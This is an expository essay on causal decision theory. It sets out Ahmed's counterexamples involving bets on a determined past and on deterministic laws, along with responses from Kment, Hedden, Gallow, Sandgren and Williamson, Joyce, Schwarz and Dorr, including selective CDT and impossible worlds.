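Kment argues that difference-making is a test for causes, and that the test works because of the determination idea. He compares it to a detective's reasoning. The murderer must have been at the scene of the crime, so if everyone except the butler was somewhere else, the butler did it, even if he left no traces. Now suppose you bake a cake with ingredients A, B and C, and it tastes chalky. You bake another with only B and C, keeping everything else that matters the same, and it tastes good. So B, C and the other conditions did not determine a chalky taste. But the causes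 of the chalky taste must together have determined it. A is the only other candidate, so A was one of the causes. If you know enough about B and C, you can use simple counterfactual reasoning to work out how the second cake would have tasted without baking it.

The test needs an adjustment if the past determines everything that comes later. Suppose Fred insults his boss and is fired a week later. The laws and the facts up to the time of the insult, excluding the insult itself, still determine the dismissal, if only because they determine the insult. We still need to know whether they also determine the dismissal in some other way, perhaps through Fred's poor work. Kment weakens the list of facts and laws just enough that it no longer determines the insult, and then checks whether Fred is still fired. The worlds that fit the weakened list best are the ones Lewis's rule picks out, in which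 a small violation of law prevents the insult.

Lewis's mixture of actual history and broken law is therefore clearly useful for isolating what the insult contributed. It doesn't follow that an agent should consult the same worlds when she makes a decision. We can suppose that a law is broken when we trace causes, even though she ought to take that law for granted when she chooses.

The test can also show only that something was a cause, not that it wasn't. The butler could have killed his victim while the gardener looked on, so finding out that the gardener was there does not clear the butler. Similarly, if we leave your press out of Button, the remaining facts still determine the improvement, because they include Mary's settled intention to press. The test therefore cannot establish that your press was a cause, but it may still have been one.

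In rare cases, an event can also depend on another without being its effect. Kment takes an example from Peter Lipton, in which a hydrogen bomb explodes in Detroit at noon and the pressure wave destroys Ann Arbor at 12:03. After the explosion, only a huge violation of the laws of nature could save Ann Arbor, so in the closest worlds where the city survives, the bomb never went off. If Ann Arbor had not been destroyed, then, Detroit would not have been either, even though Ann Arbor's destruction did not cause Detroit's.

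Kment concludes that supporters of Optimal Effect face a dilemma. If they replace beliefs about causes with credences in counterfactuals, they get Button right, but he thinks they give bad advice about certain bets on the past and the laws. If they instead use beliefs about causes that are not beliefs about counterfactuals, they get Button wrong.

Kment's own proposal avoids both problems by having you hold fixed the facts your decision does not affect. One of them is that Mary will press her button before midnight. Her press is in the future, but nothing you decide causes it. This fact, together with the laws and other unaffected facts, entails that the world will improve whether or not you press, so both options have the value of an improved world. Kment still needs causation to sort the facts you hold fixed from those you don't, but he gives an outcome no extra weight for being something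 you caused.

### Hedden's case for counterfactuals

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (*Mind*, 2023), Hedden argues that decision theorists should keep using counterfactuals but stop claiming that their theory is causal. Gallow quotes him as saying that counterfactual decision theory is "importantly different from, and superior to, causal decision theory, properly so-called". Hedden says causation and counterfactual dependence differ in cases of overdetermination, constitution and determinism, and that relying on counterfactuals leads to the right choice in all three.

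His example of overdetermination is about a window you want broken, by whatever means. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw one too, your rock will knock the other aside and break the window itself, at the cost of some effort. Suppose the broken window is worth 10 to you and the effort costs you 1. You would end up with 9 if you threw and 10 if you did nothing, so the counterfactual formula tells you to do nothing. The rule that rewards causing gives 9 for throwing and 0 for doing nothing. (Since your rock stops the other one, this is preemption, as in Button, but Hedden's point also applies to two stones that strike together.)

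In a case of constitution, an action is itself part of what the agent wants. You have an hour before dinner, and you can go for a walk or sit at home. You like walking, and you would rather have cake than jello for dessert. Dinner is already made, so your choice has no influence on the dessert. Gallow assigns these values:

| | Cake | Jello |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 4 | 2 |
| Stay at home | 2 | 0 |

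You should obviously go for the walk. But going for the walk does not cause you to have a walk, because it is the walk, and nothing causes itself. If a theory counted only the effects of your choice, nothing would favor either option. A theory that uses counterfactuals avoids this problem, because it is trivially true that if you went for a walk, you would go for a walk. If you think cake and jello are equally likely, walking is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and staying at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

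Gallow points out that Lewis's version of CDT gives the same figures. Lewis requires states to be distinct from the agent's choice, so "there is cake" can be a state but "I go for a walk" cannot. His formula uses the value of an action and a state together, which includes the value of the walk.

Hedden suspects that Lewis's dependency hypotheses could include facts about which action you perform, since your action does not causally depend on itself. A hypothesis that you stay at home would be incompatible with walking, and the formula would give no answer. Gallow replies that this mixes up two definitions, neither of which allows such facts. Skyrms's hypotheses describe factors outside your influence, and your choice is within your influence. Lewis's describe how the things you care about depend on your actions, and a statement of which action you perform does not describe that.

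### What "causal" refers to

Hedden accepts that, according to existing versions of CDT, you should not throw the rock. He objects that this verdict conflicts with CDT's guiding idea, which is to evaluate actions by how likely they are to cause good results. Gallow thinks this was never the idea behind CDT.

Gallow distinguishes token causation from causal influence. Token causation relates particular happenings, as in "your throw caused the window to break". Causal influence relates questions that could have had different answers, as in "whether you throw affects whether the window breaks". If you throw the rock, the first sentence is true and the second is false. Gallow connects token causation with responsibility and influence with control. You would owe the owner a new window because your throw broke it, even though you had no control over whether it broke. Someone deciding what to do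 needs to know what she can control, so being to blame for the damage is no reason to think that throwing gets her anything.

On this reading, CDT is causal because it requires an agent to ignore whatever she cannot influence. Gallow supports the reading by citing the theory's founders, who all stated it with counterfactuals except Skyrms, who accepted a counterfactual version. Joyce wrote that to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done". But Lewis's 1981 paper opens by linking the best action to what the agent believes will "most tend to cause good results", and Skyrms also wrote of "causal consequences". Gallow calls these slips, made before philosophers had carefully separated token causation from influence. The slogan is harmless in ordinary decisions, where people control the effects of their choices and do not care about the choices themselves.

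Later writers have kept both ways of talking. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* says causal decision theorists share the conviction that rational agents act "to causally promote the good", but its general framework is Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, call a counterfactual model of deliberation characteristic of CDT. Gallow seems right about the history, since a theory's advice comes from its formula, and none of these formulas assigns extra value to causing what would have happened anyway. But Hedden is right that the slogan is false, and the theory's name understandably leads people to take it seriously. Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, says the name reflects the view that a theory of causation comes before a theory of decision.

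Dropping the word "causal" might not remove causation from the theory. Kment gives a variant of an example by Dorothy Edgington. Just before a lottery draw whose result is a matter of chance, you turn down ticket 17, and 17 wins. If you had bought the ticket, you would have won. But it is not true that 17 would still have won if the company had used a different machine. The natural explanation is that the result was causally independent of your purchase but not of the machine. If so, people need beliefs about causal influence to evaluate some of the counterfactuals that Hedden relies on.

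Some of the disagreement is openly about words. Hedden says his only objection to Joyce is "terminological", because he thinks Joyce should not call himself a causal decision theorist. Hedden and Gallow also agree about what to do in the cases of the rock and the walk.

Hedden's formula and Lewis's differ in substance when there is no fact about which outcome an action would lead to. Hedden doubts there would then be precise chances for Lewis's formula to use. Joyce has the same doubt about some cases. He asks what the chance is that a child you never had would have grown up to be a dentist, and says there is no answer. If Lewis's formula needs such a chance, it gives no advice, while imaging can still give some. But Hedden is inclined to think there is always a fact about which outcome would follow. If he is right, his formula and Lewis's agree in ordinary decisions.

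A larger disagreement about choice arises when an agent bets on whether the past and the laws determine what she does. Hedden thinks causal and counterfactual decision theories also give different advice in this case. Gallow thinks the advice depends on whether the counterfactuals keep the exact past fixed, and causal decision theorists disagree about that.

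## Betting on a past that determines the choice

Arif Ahmed devised a bet of this kind to show that CDT is false. In the tidied version that Kment gives, you must either raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws of nature of the actual world, necessitates that you do not raise your arm. Whichever you do, you accept a bet on P:

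| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You are certain that determinism is true. You are also certain that you have no causal influence on the past or the laws of nature, so nothing you do now affects whether P is true.

### What each theory recommends

P is about yesterday and the actual laws. On Lewis's rule for counterfactuals, P therefore has the same truth value in the closest worlds where you raise your arm as in the closest worlds where you keep it down. So CDT uses your overall credence in P to assess both options:

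raising: 10 × Cr(P) − 1 × (1 − Cr(P)) = 11Cr(P) − 1

keeping it down: 1 × Cr(P) − 10 × (1 − Cr(P)) = 11Cr(P) − 10

CDT values raising your arm at $9 more than keeping it down, whatever your credence in P. Even if you are sure that you will keep your arm down, and therefore sure that P is true, CDT values raising it at $10 and keeping it down at $1.

But you also know that determinism is true. If you keep your arm down, then yesterday's state and the laws necessitated that you would, so P is true and you win $1. If you raise it, P is false and you lose $1. EDT therefore values raising your arm at −1 and keeping it down at 1, because your credence in P is 0 given that you raise it and 1 given that you don't. Kment gets the same values by holding fixed a fact that your decision does not affect, which is that under the laws P is true if and only if you keep your arm down. He agrees with Ahmed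 that you should keep your arm down.

The payoffs have the same structure as in Newcomb's problem. The truth of P is worth $11 to you whichever option you take, just as the million is worth the same to one-boxers and two-boxers. Raising your arm is worth an extra $9 whether or not P is true, like the $1,000 in the transparent box. This structure makes CDT's advice independent of your credences. In McNamara's $1 bet, by contrast, CDT recommends accepting if your credence that you are determined to accept is above 0.5.

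In Ahmed's original case, the agent is highly confident of determinism but not certain of it. This doesn't change CDT's calculation. For EDT, raising is still worth −1, since nobody raises her arm if the past and the laws rule it out. Keeping it down is worth less than before, because there is a chance that nothing determined the choice, in which case P is false and she loses $10. With these payoffs, EDT still recommends keeping the arm down if her credence in P given that she does so is above 9/11, or about 82%.

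### Ahmed's argument

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers the bets to Suzie, who accepts one by raising her hand and the other by lowering it. P now concerns the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, long before any small violation of the laws of nature that might make her hand move differently. Ahmed argues that if CDT is true, it gives Suzie correct advice, but that it advises her to raise her hand when the correct advice is to lower it. He concludes that CDT is false.

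The first premise depends on soft determinism, the view that the past and the laws determine what Suzie does and that she nevertheless does it freely. Ahmed needs "freely" to mean only that there is some point in her deliberating, so that a decision theory ought to apply to her choice.

For the second premise, Ahmed has to show that P would have had the same truth value whatever Suzie did. This is why P mentions the laws of the *actual* world. Suppose those laws guarantee that Suzie lowers her hand now if a certain electron was in a certain state that Christmas. Then P is true in every possible world where the electron was in that state, including worlds where a violation of law makes her raise her hand. Whether P is true in a world depends only on how things were there in 10 million BC, and under Lewis's rule the closest worlds do not differ about that. Accounts on which the distant past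 would have been slightly different deny this premise. Ahmed calculates with Gibbard and Harper's formula, but he thinks any theory worth calling causal will obey Causal Dominance and so give the same advice.

He finds the third premise too obvious to need much argument. Suzie can know in advance that everyone in her situation who lowers her hand wins $1 and everyone who raises it loses $1. A bookmaker could repeat the game and take any amount of money from people who raise their hands.

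Ahmed also offers a description of the bets that he finds more forceful. Among the worlds CDT considers, raising wins $10 only in those where P is true and Suzie still raises her hand, which would violate the actual laws. So raising in effect wins $10 if the laws are broken in the next few minutes and loses $1 if they hold. Lowering wins $1 if they hold and loses $10 if they are broken. Suzie is certain that the laws will hold, but CDT advises her to raise her hand, which amounts to betting that they will be broken.

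Ahmed compares the mistake to one a tennis bettor might make. Suppose an oracle says that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, and that Nadal will win all of those on clay. It would be foolish to use the 95% figure to bet on their next clay match. He thinks CDT similarly judges the options by how they do across a range of nearby worlds, even though Suzie knows how they do in the actual one.

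### His replies to objections

One objection is that the table lists outcomes that cannot happen. If Suzie is certain of determinism, she knows she will not win $10 or lose $10. Once we delete those two cells, raising gets −$1, lowering gets $1, and CDT surely agrees that she should lower her hand. Ahmed replies that a causal decision theorist is not entitled to delete them. Before Suzie decides, she has some credence that P is true. This is also her credence that P would be true if she raised her hand, so by CDT's own formula the $10 gets some weight. (Toby Solomon draws a different moral in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, where he argues that inconsistent combinations like this one have no sensible utility and leave CDT's expected utilities undefined.)

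Another reply is that Suzie's choice does influence the past, as an agency theory of causation might imply. Ahmed would then settle for the conclusion that, if CDT is true, everything we do causally influences the distant past.

A third objection is that CDT does recommend a sure loss, but that this is nothing new. If the oracle in Newcomb's problem is certain to be right, two-boxers are certain to end up with $1,000 while one-boxers get a million. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people accept two-boxing even then, whereas everyone he asked about his bets, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower their hand. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that CDT must somehow recommend this too. He adds that it may not matter much what CDT tells people who believe in an unerring oracle, because only a crank would believe in one, whereas plenty of sensible people believe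 in determinism.

Finally, a defender of CDT could give up soft determinism and say that if the past settles Suzie's choice, she is not free and CDT has no advice to give her. Ahmed objects that decision theory should apply to the decisions people actually face, whether or not they turn out to be free in some more demanding sense. He also describes a version with chancy laws. Let Q be a proposition about the distant past. The laws require Suzie to be 80% confident that Q is true if she takes the second bet and false if she takes the first:

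| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $3 | −$1 |
| Second bet | $1 | −$3 |

CDT recommends the first bet, which pays $2 more in each column. If Suzie's 80% confidence holds given either choice, though, people who take the first bet average 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20, and people who take the second average $0.20. Ahmed says CDT still recommends betting against the laws. But this version is much less persuasive, because no outcome in the table conflicts with the laws. It has the structure of Newcomb's problem with an oracle who is right 80% of the time, and a committed two-boxer will readily take the first bet.

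### Is it a new problem?

So much depends on whether the original bet is more troubling for CDT than Newcomb's problem. Schwarz doubts that it is, and in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* he argues that the wording of the bets makes lowering your hand look better than it is.

A bet that everything is just as it actually is seems impossible to lose. But if you take it, it also seems that you would have won by betting against it, since making a different bet would have made things differ from how they actually are. Schwarz thinks "everything is just as it actually is" expresses a trivial truth when we first hear the offer and a very specific claim about the actual world when we consider the alternative. A bet on what the laws of the actual world necessitate can shift in meaning in the same way. We naturally take it as a bet on whether you are determined to lower your hand, and you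 have control over that. CDT would then recommend betting that you are determined to lower it.

He has a related worry about how the bookmaker settles the bet. If the bookmaker infers whether P is true only from what you do, then your payoff depends on your action and not on the past, so you should lower your hand.

Schwarz therefore prefers a version without bets. In it, you have strong evidence for a particular system of deterministic laws. You would like the state of the world 10,000 years ago to have been one that, together with those laws, entails that you lower your hand, but you would also quite like to raise your hand. Schwarz thinks this looks like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state of the world as the prediction. He leans weakly towards raising your hand, because your hand is all you control, though he is also tempted to say there is no fact about what you should do.

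His version is clearer, and the unanimity that Ahmed found in seminars and pubs may be partly due to the wording. But careful wording does not remove the sure loss. If you are certain that the system of laws is true, you still know that you will get what you want most only if you lower your hand. The case does differ from most versions of Newcomb's problem, because getting both of the things you want would require a violation of the laws of nature, not just a mistake by an oracle.

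### Selective causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson use this difference to revise CDT. In their example, Simone is convinced that the universe follows deterministic laws. She can bet on H, a proposition about the past to which she gives a credence of 0.99. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if H is false. But she knows that H, together with the laws, determines that she will not bet. CDT values betting at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90 and recommends it, even though she could not win the car without a violation of the laws.

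Sandgren and Williamson grant that the counterfactual "if Simone bet, she would win the car" may well be true. They think she should ignore it when deciding, because acting on it would mean acting in the hope that the laws are different. In their view, a counterfactual is irrelevant to a decision if the agent is certain that making its consequent true, given its antecedent, would violate the actual laws.

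Their theory, selective causal decision theory, has three steps. First, the agent sets aside every combination of an option and a dependency hypothesis that she is certain would require a violation of law. Next, for each option A, she adjusts her credences by assuming that none of the hypotheses she has set aside for A is true. If D_A says that one of those hypotheses is true, the utility of the option is then

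U(A) = Σ_K Cr(K | not D_A) · V(A ∧ K)

and she chooses an option for which this is highest, ignoring any option for which she has set aside every hypothesis.

Ahmed's bet has two dependency hypotheses, P and its negation. Someone certain of determinism sets aside P when she assesses raising her arm, so her adjusted credence that P is false is 1 and raising it is worth −1. When she assesses keeping it down, she sets aside the negation of P, so keeping it down is worth 1. Simone sets aside H when she assesses betting, which is then worth −$10, so she refuses. Ordinary CDT cannot ignore a single cell of a decision table in this way, because it can give a cell no weight only by giving no credence to the whole column.

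Selective CDT leaves most decisions unchanged. Someone who believes in determinism knows that some of the outcomes she is considering would violate a law of nature, but she usually doesn't know which ones, so she doesn't set any aside. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, a mistaken prediction is unlikely, but the player has no reason to think it would violate a law, so selective CDT recommends two-boxing.

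Ahmed would say that a theory that ignores these cells is no longer causal. Sandgren and Williamson reply that the calculation of expected utility is causal, but that an agent may use other considerations to decide which outcomes go into it. They insist that they exclude winning $10 because you cannot lawfully bring it about, not because raising your arm is evidence against P. The motivations differ, but in Ahmed's bet both reasons exclude the same cells.

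In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon (2022) grants that selective CDT avoids Ahmed's counterexamples and lets people deliberate about choices they believe to be determined. But he doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem, which he regards as the whole point of having a causal theory. The rule gives grounds for this doubt. If you are certain that the facts behind the oracle's prediction, together with the laws, determine that you do what she predicted, you set aside both cells in which she is wrong. That leaves $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so you should one-box.

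Ahmed has a broader objection, which would make selective CDT recommend one-boxing in every Newcomb problem. He argues that any fallible oracle can be seen as a lottery between an oracle who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. If the player treated these as the two states, selective CDT would agree with EDT. Sandgren and Williamson reply that the states in their theory must be dependency hypotheses, and that "the oracle is certainly right" does not specify what the player would get by taking each option. Their reply answers the lottery argument, but it doesn't help with an oracle whose success the laws guarantee.

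### High confidence and a biased coin

Sandgren and Williamson consider how sure the agent must be that an outcome would break a law before she can ignore it. They discuss three answers without choosing between them: she must be certain, she must be highly confident, or she must know it. The first makes an abrupt distinction between certainty and near-certainty. The second needs a threshold for high confidence, which is hard to set, though they suggest that the threshold could be vague.

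The choice between requiring certainty and requiring only high confidence matters for Ahmed's original case. Suppose your credence is 0.495 that the past and the laws determine that you keep your arm down, 0.495 that they determine that you raise it, and 0.01 that they leave the matter open. You are still certain that raising your arm while P is true would break the laws, so raising it is worth −1. But keeping your arm down while P is false might be lawful, because your choice might not be determined. If certainty is required, you can't ignore that cell, and keeping your arm down is worth 0.495 × 1 − 0.505 × 10 = −4.555. The theory then recommends raising your arm, the advice it was meant to avoid. If high confidence is enough, you can ignore the cell, and raising your arm is again worth −1 and keeping it down 1.

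Dividing the states more finely, into the three possibilities just listed, would help. When you assess keeping your arm down, you would set aside the possibility that you are determined to raise it, which gives a value of about 0.78. But Sandgren and Williamson distinguish dependency hypotheses only by which outcome each option would lead to. The payoffs in this bet are the same whether you are determined to raise your arm or undetermined, so on their definition these two possibilities belong to a single hypothesis.

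Kment describes a variant that causes trouble even for someone certain of determinism. Yesterday, while you were away, someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. If you raise your arm, you win $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, you win $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Otherwise you get nothing. Your choice is not evidence about the coin. On CDT, with P as before, the values are

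raising: Cr(P) + 0.4 × (1 − Cr(P)) = 0.6Cr(P) + 0.4

keeping it down: 0.6Cr(P)

so you should raise your arm. Kment thinks this is wrong. You know that if you raise your arm, P is false, so you can win only if the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, P is true, and you win if it landed tails. Your chance of winning is 0.4 if you raise your arm and 0.6 if you don't.

According to Kment, selective CDT does not correct the mistake, because you could win or lose with either option without violating the laws of nature. Both outcomes are therefore relevant to each option, and the theory gives the same recommendation as ordinary CDT. Kment states the theory in terms of outcomes, whereas Sandgren and Williamson's three steps exclude combinations of options and hypotheses. Their version does exclude some combinations here, such as raising your arm when P is true and the coin landed tails, but it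 still favors raising. If your credence in P is 0.5, raising your arm is worth about 0.57 and keeping it down about 0.43.

As in the case of high confidence, the hypotheses are too coarse. If the coin has landed heads, you win by raising your arm and lose by keeping it down, whether or not P is true, so "heads" is a single hypothesis. It covers both a situation in which you could lawfully raise your arm and one in which you could not, and the rule cannot exclude one without the other. If the states also specified whether P is true, you would get Kment's figures of 0.4 and 0.6. Sandgren and Williamson could adopt such states, but they would then be choosing them for what they specify about determination as well as about the results of each option. Kment's rule needs no such adjustment, because it assesses each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

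### Whether a determined agent faces a choice

Other causal decision theorists keep the formula and question whether the agent has a decision to make. Sobel says that a player who believes in an infallible oracle cannot consistently think that both actions are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson point out that, by the same reasoning, nobody who believes in determinism could consistently think that two actions were open to her. Philosophers who think determinism is compatible with free choice already reject that conclusion.

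Joyce also says that an agent in such a case could not have done otherwise, and so could not have done better. Kment discusses Joyce's reply to a version in which you are highly confident, but not certain, that a deterministic principle L is a law. The payoffs are the same as before, but the bets are on a proposition about yesterday. If L is a law, the proposition's truth rules out raising your arm and its falsity rules out keeping it down. If L is not a law, the past and the laws leave both options open. Joyce holds that you face a real choice only if L is false, and that you should therefore assess your options on that assumption. If q is your credence in the proposition given that L is false, raising your arm is worth 11q − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11q − 10, so Joyce defends raising it.

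Kment isn't convinced that determination rules out a real decision, since the past and the laws might determine what you do by determining that you decide to do it. It is also unclear how to extend Joyce's reply to someone certain of determinism, who has no credence left for the possibility in which she is supposed to have a choice. Kment's main objection, though, is another bet:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
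|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet on indeterminism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

Suppose your credence in determinism is 0.99 and your choice is no evidence either way. Betting on determinism has an expected value of $990,000, and betting on indeterminism has an expected value of −$989,999.99. But if you should assess your options as if determinism were false, the first bet is worth $0 and the second is worth $1. You would then bet on indeterminism, accepting a nearly certain loss of a million dollars for a small chance to win one dollar.

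This is decisive against the rule that people should always deliberate as if nothing determined their choice, but Joyce may not accept that rule. He told McNamara in conversation that certainty of determinism does not alone stop an agent from seeing herself as free, and that the difficulty arises only in certain decision problems. Sandgren and Williamson attribute a similar view to him, on which an agent who describes her situation so that each state entails a single act "is engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella could use states like "it rains and the laws determine that I take the umbrella", but she can instead use rain and no rain, and then she has a choice. In Kment's bet, neither "determinism is true" nor "determinism is false" entails that you make a particular bet, so Joyce could count it as a genuine decision and recommend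 betting on determinism.

In Ahmed's case there is no such way out, because the payoffs depend on the facts that determine the choice. But it is odd that this should matter. Sandgren and Williamson ask why caring about whether a deterministic hypothesis is true would affect whether you face a decision. You are as ignorant of what the past and the laws determine you to do as you are on any other day.

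They also describe a case in which Joyce's criterion gives no clear answer. There are three options, and each state rules out exactly one of them:

| | P (rules out the first) | Q (rules out the second) | R (rules out the third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second option | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Third option | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every state leaves two options open, so the agent has a choice whichever state is actual. If she gives weight to every cell and is fairly confident of P, she will take the first option for the sake of the 100, which she cannot lawfully get. Selective CDT excludes the cells that the states rule out and assigns the three options values of 0, 10 and 10, so she may take either the second or the third. Joyce could say that the agent has a choice between only two of the options, and that the state determines which two. But she doesn't know the state, so this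 would not tell her which options to compare.

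## Betting on deterministic laws

Ahmed's second counterexample to CDT is about the laws of nature. Schwarz calls it the real challenge in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, though he doubts that the bet on P is any worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem.

You are highly confident that a deterministic principle L is true, and certain that if it is true, it is a law of nature. You must affirm or deny L. You care only about speaking truly, and you know you have no influence over whether L is true. In the version in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, you are a scientist with strong theoretical arguments and many experiments in favor of L, and you have only the conclusion of your paper left to write.

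| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

Suppose your credence in L is 0.99 whether you affirm it or deny it. EDT then values affirming L at 0.99 and denying it at 0.01. That seems right, since someone who has good evidence for L and wants to tell the truth should affirm it.

### Why CDT never ranks affirming above denying

Kment gives a short proof that, under CDT combined with Lewis's rule for counterfactuals, affirming L never has a higher value than denying it. Let S be a complete description of the universe at noon yesterday.

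1. Suppose that if you affirmed L, you would speak truly. Then L is true in the closest worlds where you affirm it.
2. Lewis's rule keeps the past as it was until shortly before you speak, so S is also true in those worlds.
3. Because L is deterministic, all the possible worlds where S and L are both true have the same history, and in that history you affirm L.
4. Lewis's rule also keeps the past as it was in the closest worlds where you deny L, so S is true in them too.
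5. You do not affirm L in those worlds, so L must be false in them.
6. So if you denied L, you would speak truly.

So whenever you would speak truly by affirming L, you would also speak truly by denying it. Your credence that you would speak truly by denying L must then be at least as high as your credence that you would speak truly by affirming it. If speaking truly has value 1 and speaking falsely has value 0, these credences are the utilities of the two options. CDT therefore permits you to deny L, however strong your evidence for it.

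Some numbers show how the options compare. Assume that if L is false, it would be false whatever you did. If L is true and you are going to affirm it, you would speak truly either way. If L is true and you are going to deny it, you would speak falsely either way, because affirming it would require a violation of L. If L is false, you would speak truly only by denying it. Suppose you think you are equally likely to affirm and to deny. Then CDT gives

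affirming: 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495

denying: 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505

If you are 90% sure that you will affirm L, the value of affirming it is 0.891 and the value of denying it is 0.901. Denying L is always better by 0.01, your credence that L is false. More evidence for L narrows the gap, but as long as you have any doubt about L, CDT requires you to deny it.

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines how someone who followed this advice would have to defend herself to a colleague. She would say that she believes L, but that since she is denying it, L would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she had no way to speak truly. The colleague is unlikely to be satisfied. Schwarz reports that Joyce nevertheless defends denying L.

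### What would have been different

Lewis's rule leads to this result because the laws in the closest worlds change with your choice. But any account of counterfactuals has to change something. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, following Dorr, sets out four claims that all seem true of someone in a deterministic world who has just made a choice:

- If she had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws of nature.
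- If she had chosen differently, the initial state of the universe would have been the same.
- If she had chosen differently, something that is actually true would have been false.
- If two things would have been so, then anything they jointly necessitate would also have been so.

These claims cannot all be true. If she had chosen differently, the actual laws would have held and the initial state would have been the same. In a deterministic world, the laws and the initial state together necessitate every truth, including that she chose as she did. So everything that is actually true would still have been true, which contradicts the third claim.

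Giving up the claim that something would have been false is unattractive, because nothing would then depend on what anyone chose, and CDT would give all of a person's options the same utility. Gallow adds that many good scientific explanations rely on facts about what would have happened otherwise. Lewis gives up the claim about the laws, and Dorr gives up the claim about the initial state. One could try to soften either view by saying only that the laws or the initial state *might* have been different. Gallow thinks this is hardly better, since a person's choice doesn't seem to influence either.

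### Keeping the laws

Dorr's main argument for holding the laws fixed concerns what people would say. McNamara retells Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law, L. In a public debate, Nancy wrongly maintains that L has isolated exceptions. Nobody happens to give Frank a glass of water. Lewis's rule has the absurd consequence that if someone had given him one, the actual laws would not have held, so L would have been false and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake.

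It also sounds odd to say that if Frank had been given water, the early universe would have been different. Dorr replies that the difference would be tiny and would involve only highly specific facts, such as the exact arrangement of some atoms. We want to say that people who spend their lives trying to discover the laws of nature would still have been right if minor things had gone differently, whereas few people spend their lives trying to discover the exact positions of all the atoms at some past time.

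Holding the laws fixed in counterfactuals resolves both of Ahmed's cases. If L is true, it would be true whether you affirmed it or denied it, so affirming L has a utility of 0.99 and denying it has a utility of 0.01. In the bet on P, if you are going to keep your arm down, P is true. If you had raised your arm under the same laws, the state of the universe at noon yesterday would have been slightly different, and P would have been false. CDT therefore assigns a utility of −1 to raising your arm and 1 to keeping it down.

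Ahmed objects that a theory with this kind of dependence no longer deserves to be called causal. Schwarz replies that one can support CDT without sharing Ahmed's view of causation, because of its advice in Newcomb's problem and because it is natural to judge a choice by what would have happened otherwise. But he thinks Ahmed's objection is partly right. Suppose you keep your arm down because the past would then have been the way you wanted. Schwarz asks why this act should count as good when it did not bring about that past and you may even dislike doing it. On this theory, the act seems to get credit for a welcome fact it did nothing to produce, which is what causal decision theorists complain about in EDT.

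### Kment's mirror case

Even someone unmoved by that objection has to deal with a further bet. Kment keeps the payoffs of the bet on P but replaces P with P*, the proposition that the laws of nature and the universe's *actual* state at noon yesterday together necessitate that you do not raise your arm. You are again certain of determinism.

Whether P is true in another possible world depends on that world's past and our laws, whereas whether P* is true there depends on our past and that world's laws. On Dorr's account, the closest worlds have our laws, so P* has the same truth value in all of them. Suppose P* is true. In the closest world where you raise your arm, the state of the universe yesterday was very slightly different. But P* is about the state the universe was actually in, so it is still true in that world, and you win $10. CDT's calculation is therefore the same as the one for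 P under Lewis's rule. Raising your arm is again worth $9 more, although you know that you will lose $1 if you raise it and win $1 if you don't. Dorr's account thus avoids the problem for bets that hold the laws fixed but creates it for bets that hold the past fixed.

Schwarz's worry about wording applies here too, since P* contains the word "actually", but *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* gives a case that avoids the word. Suppose you are convinced of determinism and have very strong evidence for H, the proposition that the universe was once in a particular, fully described state. You must affirm or deny H in a paper, and you care only about the truth. The proof about L still works if L and the past swap roles. On Dorr's account, if H is true and you are going to affirm it, the closest worlds where you deny it have the same laws but a different past. H is false in those worlds, so you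 would have spoken truly by denying it. The account therefore permits you to deny H, even if you are almost certain that it is true.

A defender of Dorr could object that nobody will ever have evidence for a complete description of the universe. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, who devised selective CDT, reply in the paper that Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too, and that most causal decision theorists adopted their view because of it. That reply seems fair. Williamson and Sandgren allow that Dorr may be right about how people use "would", but they argue that a good account of ordinary speech can still be a bad guide to betting.

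### Impossible worlds

Williamson and Sandgren first propose holding both the past and the laws fixed. Possible worlds alone do not allow this under determinism, so they add impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, who argues that we need such worlds to make sense of ordinary judgments. For example, if I had dropped a cup, it might have broken, but Newtonian physics would not have become false, and the Big Bang would not have gone differently.

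On the usual view of impossible worlds, every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one. Williamson and Sandgren have to reject this, because they want the closest world where you deny L to be an impossible one with the same past and laws as ours. They also need to rule out wilder impossibilities. A world where every proposition is true is very unlike ours, whereas a world just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is fairly close. Their rule is that, other things being equal, a world is further away the more impossible things happen in it. Without a rule like this, the closest world where you fail to affirm L might be one where you also affirm it, as you actually do, and so still get the reward for affirming it.

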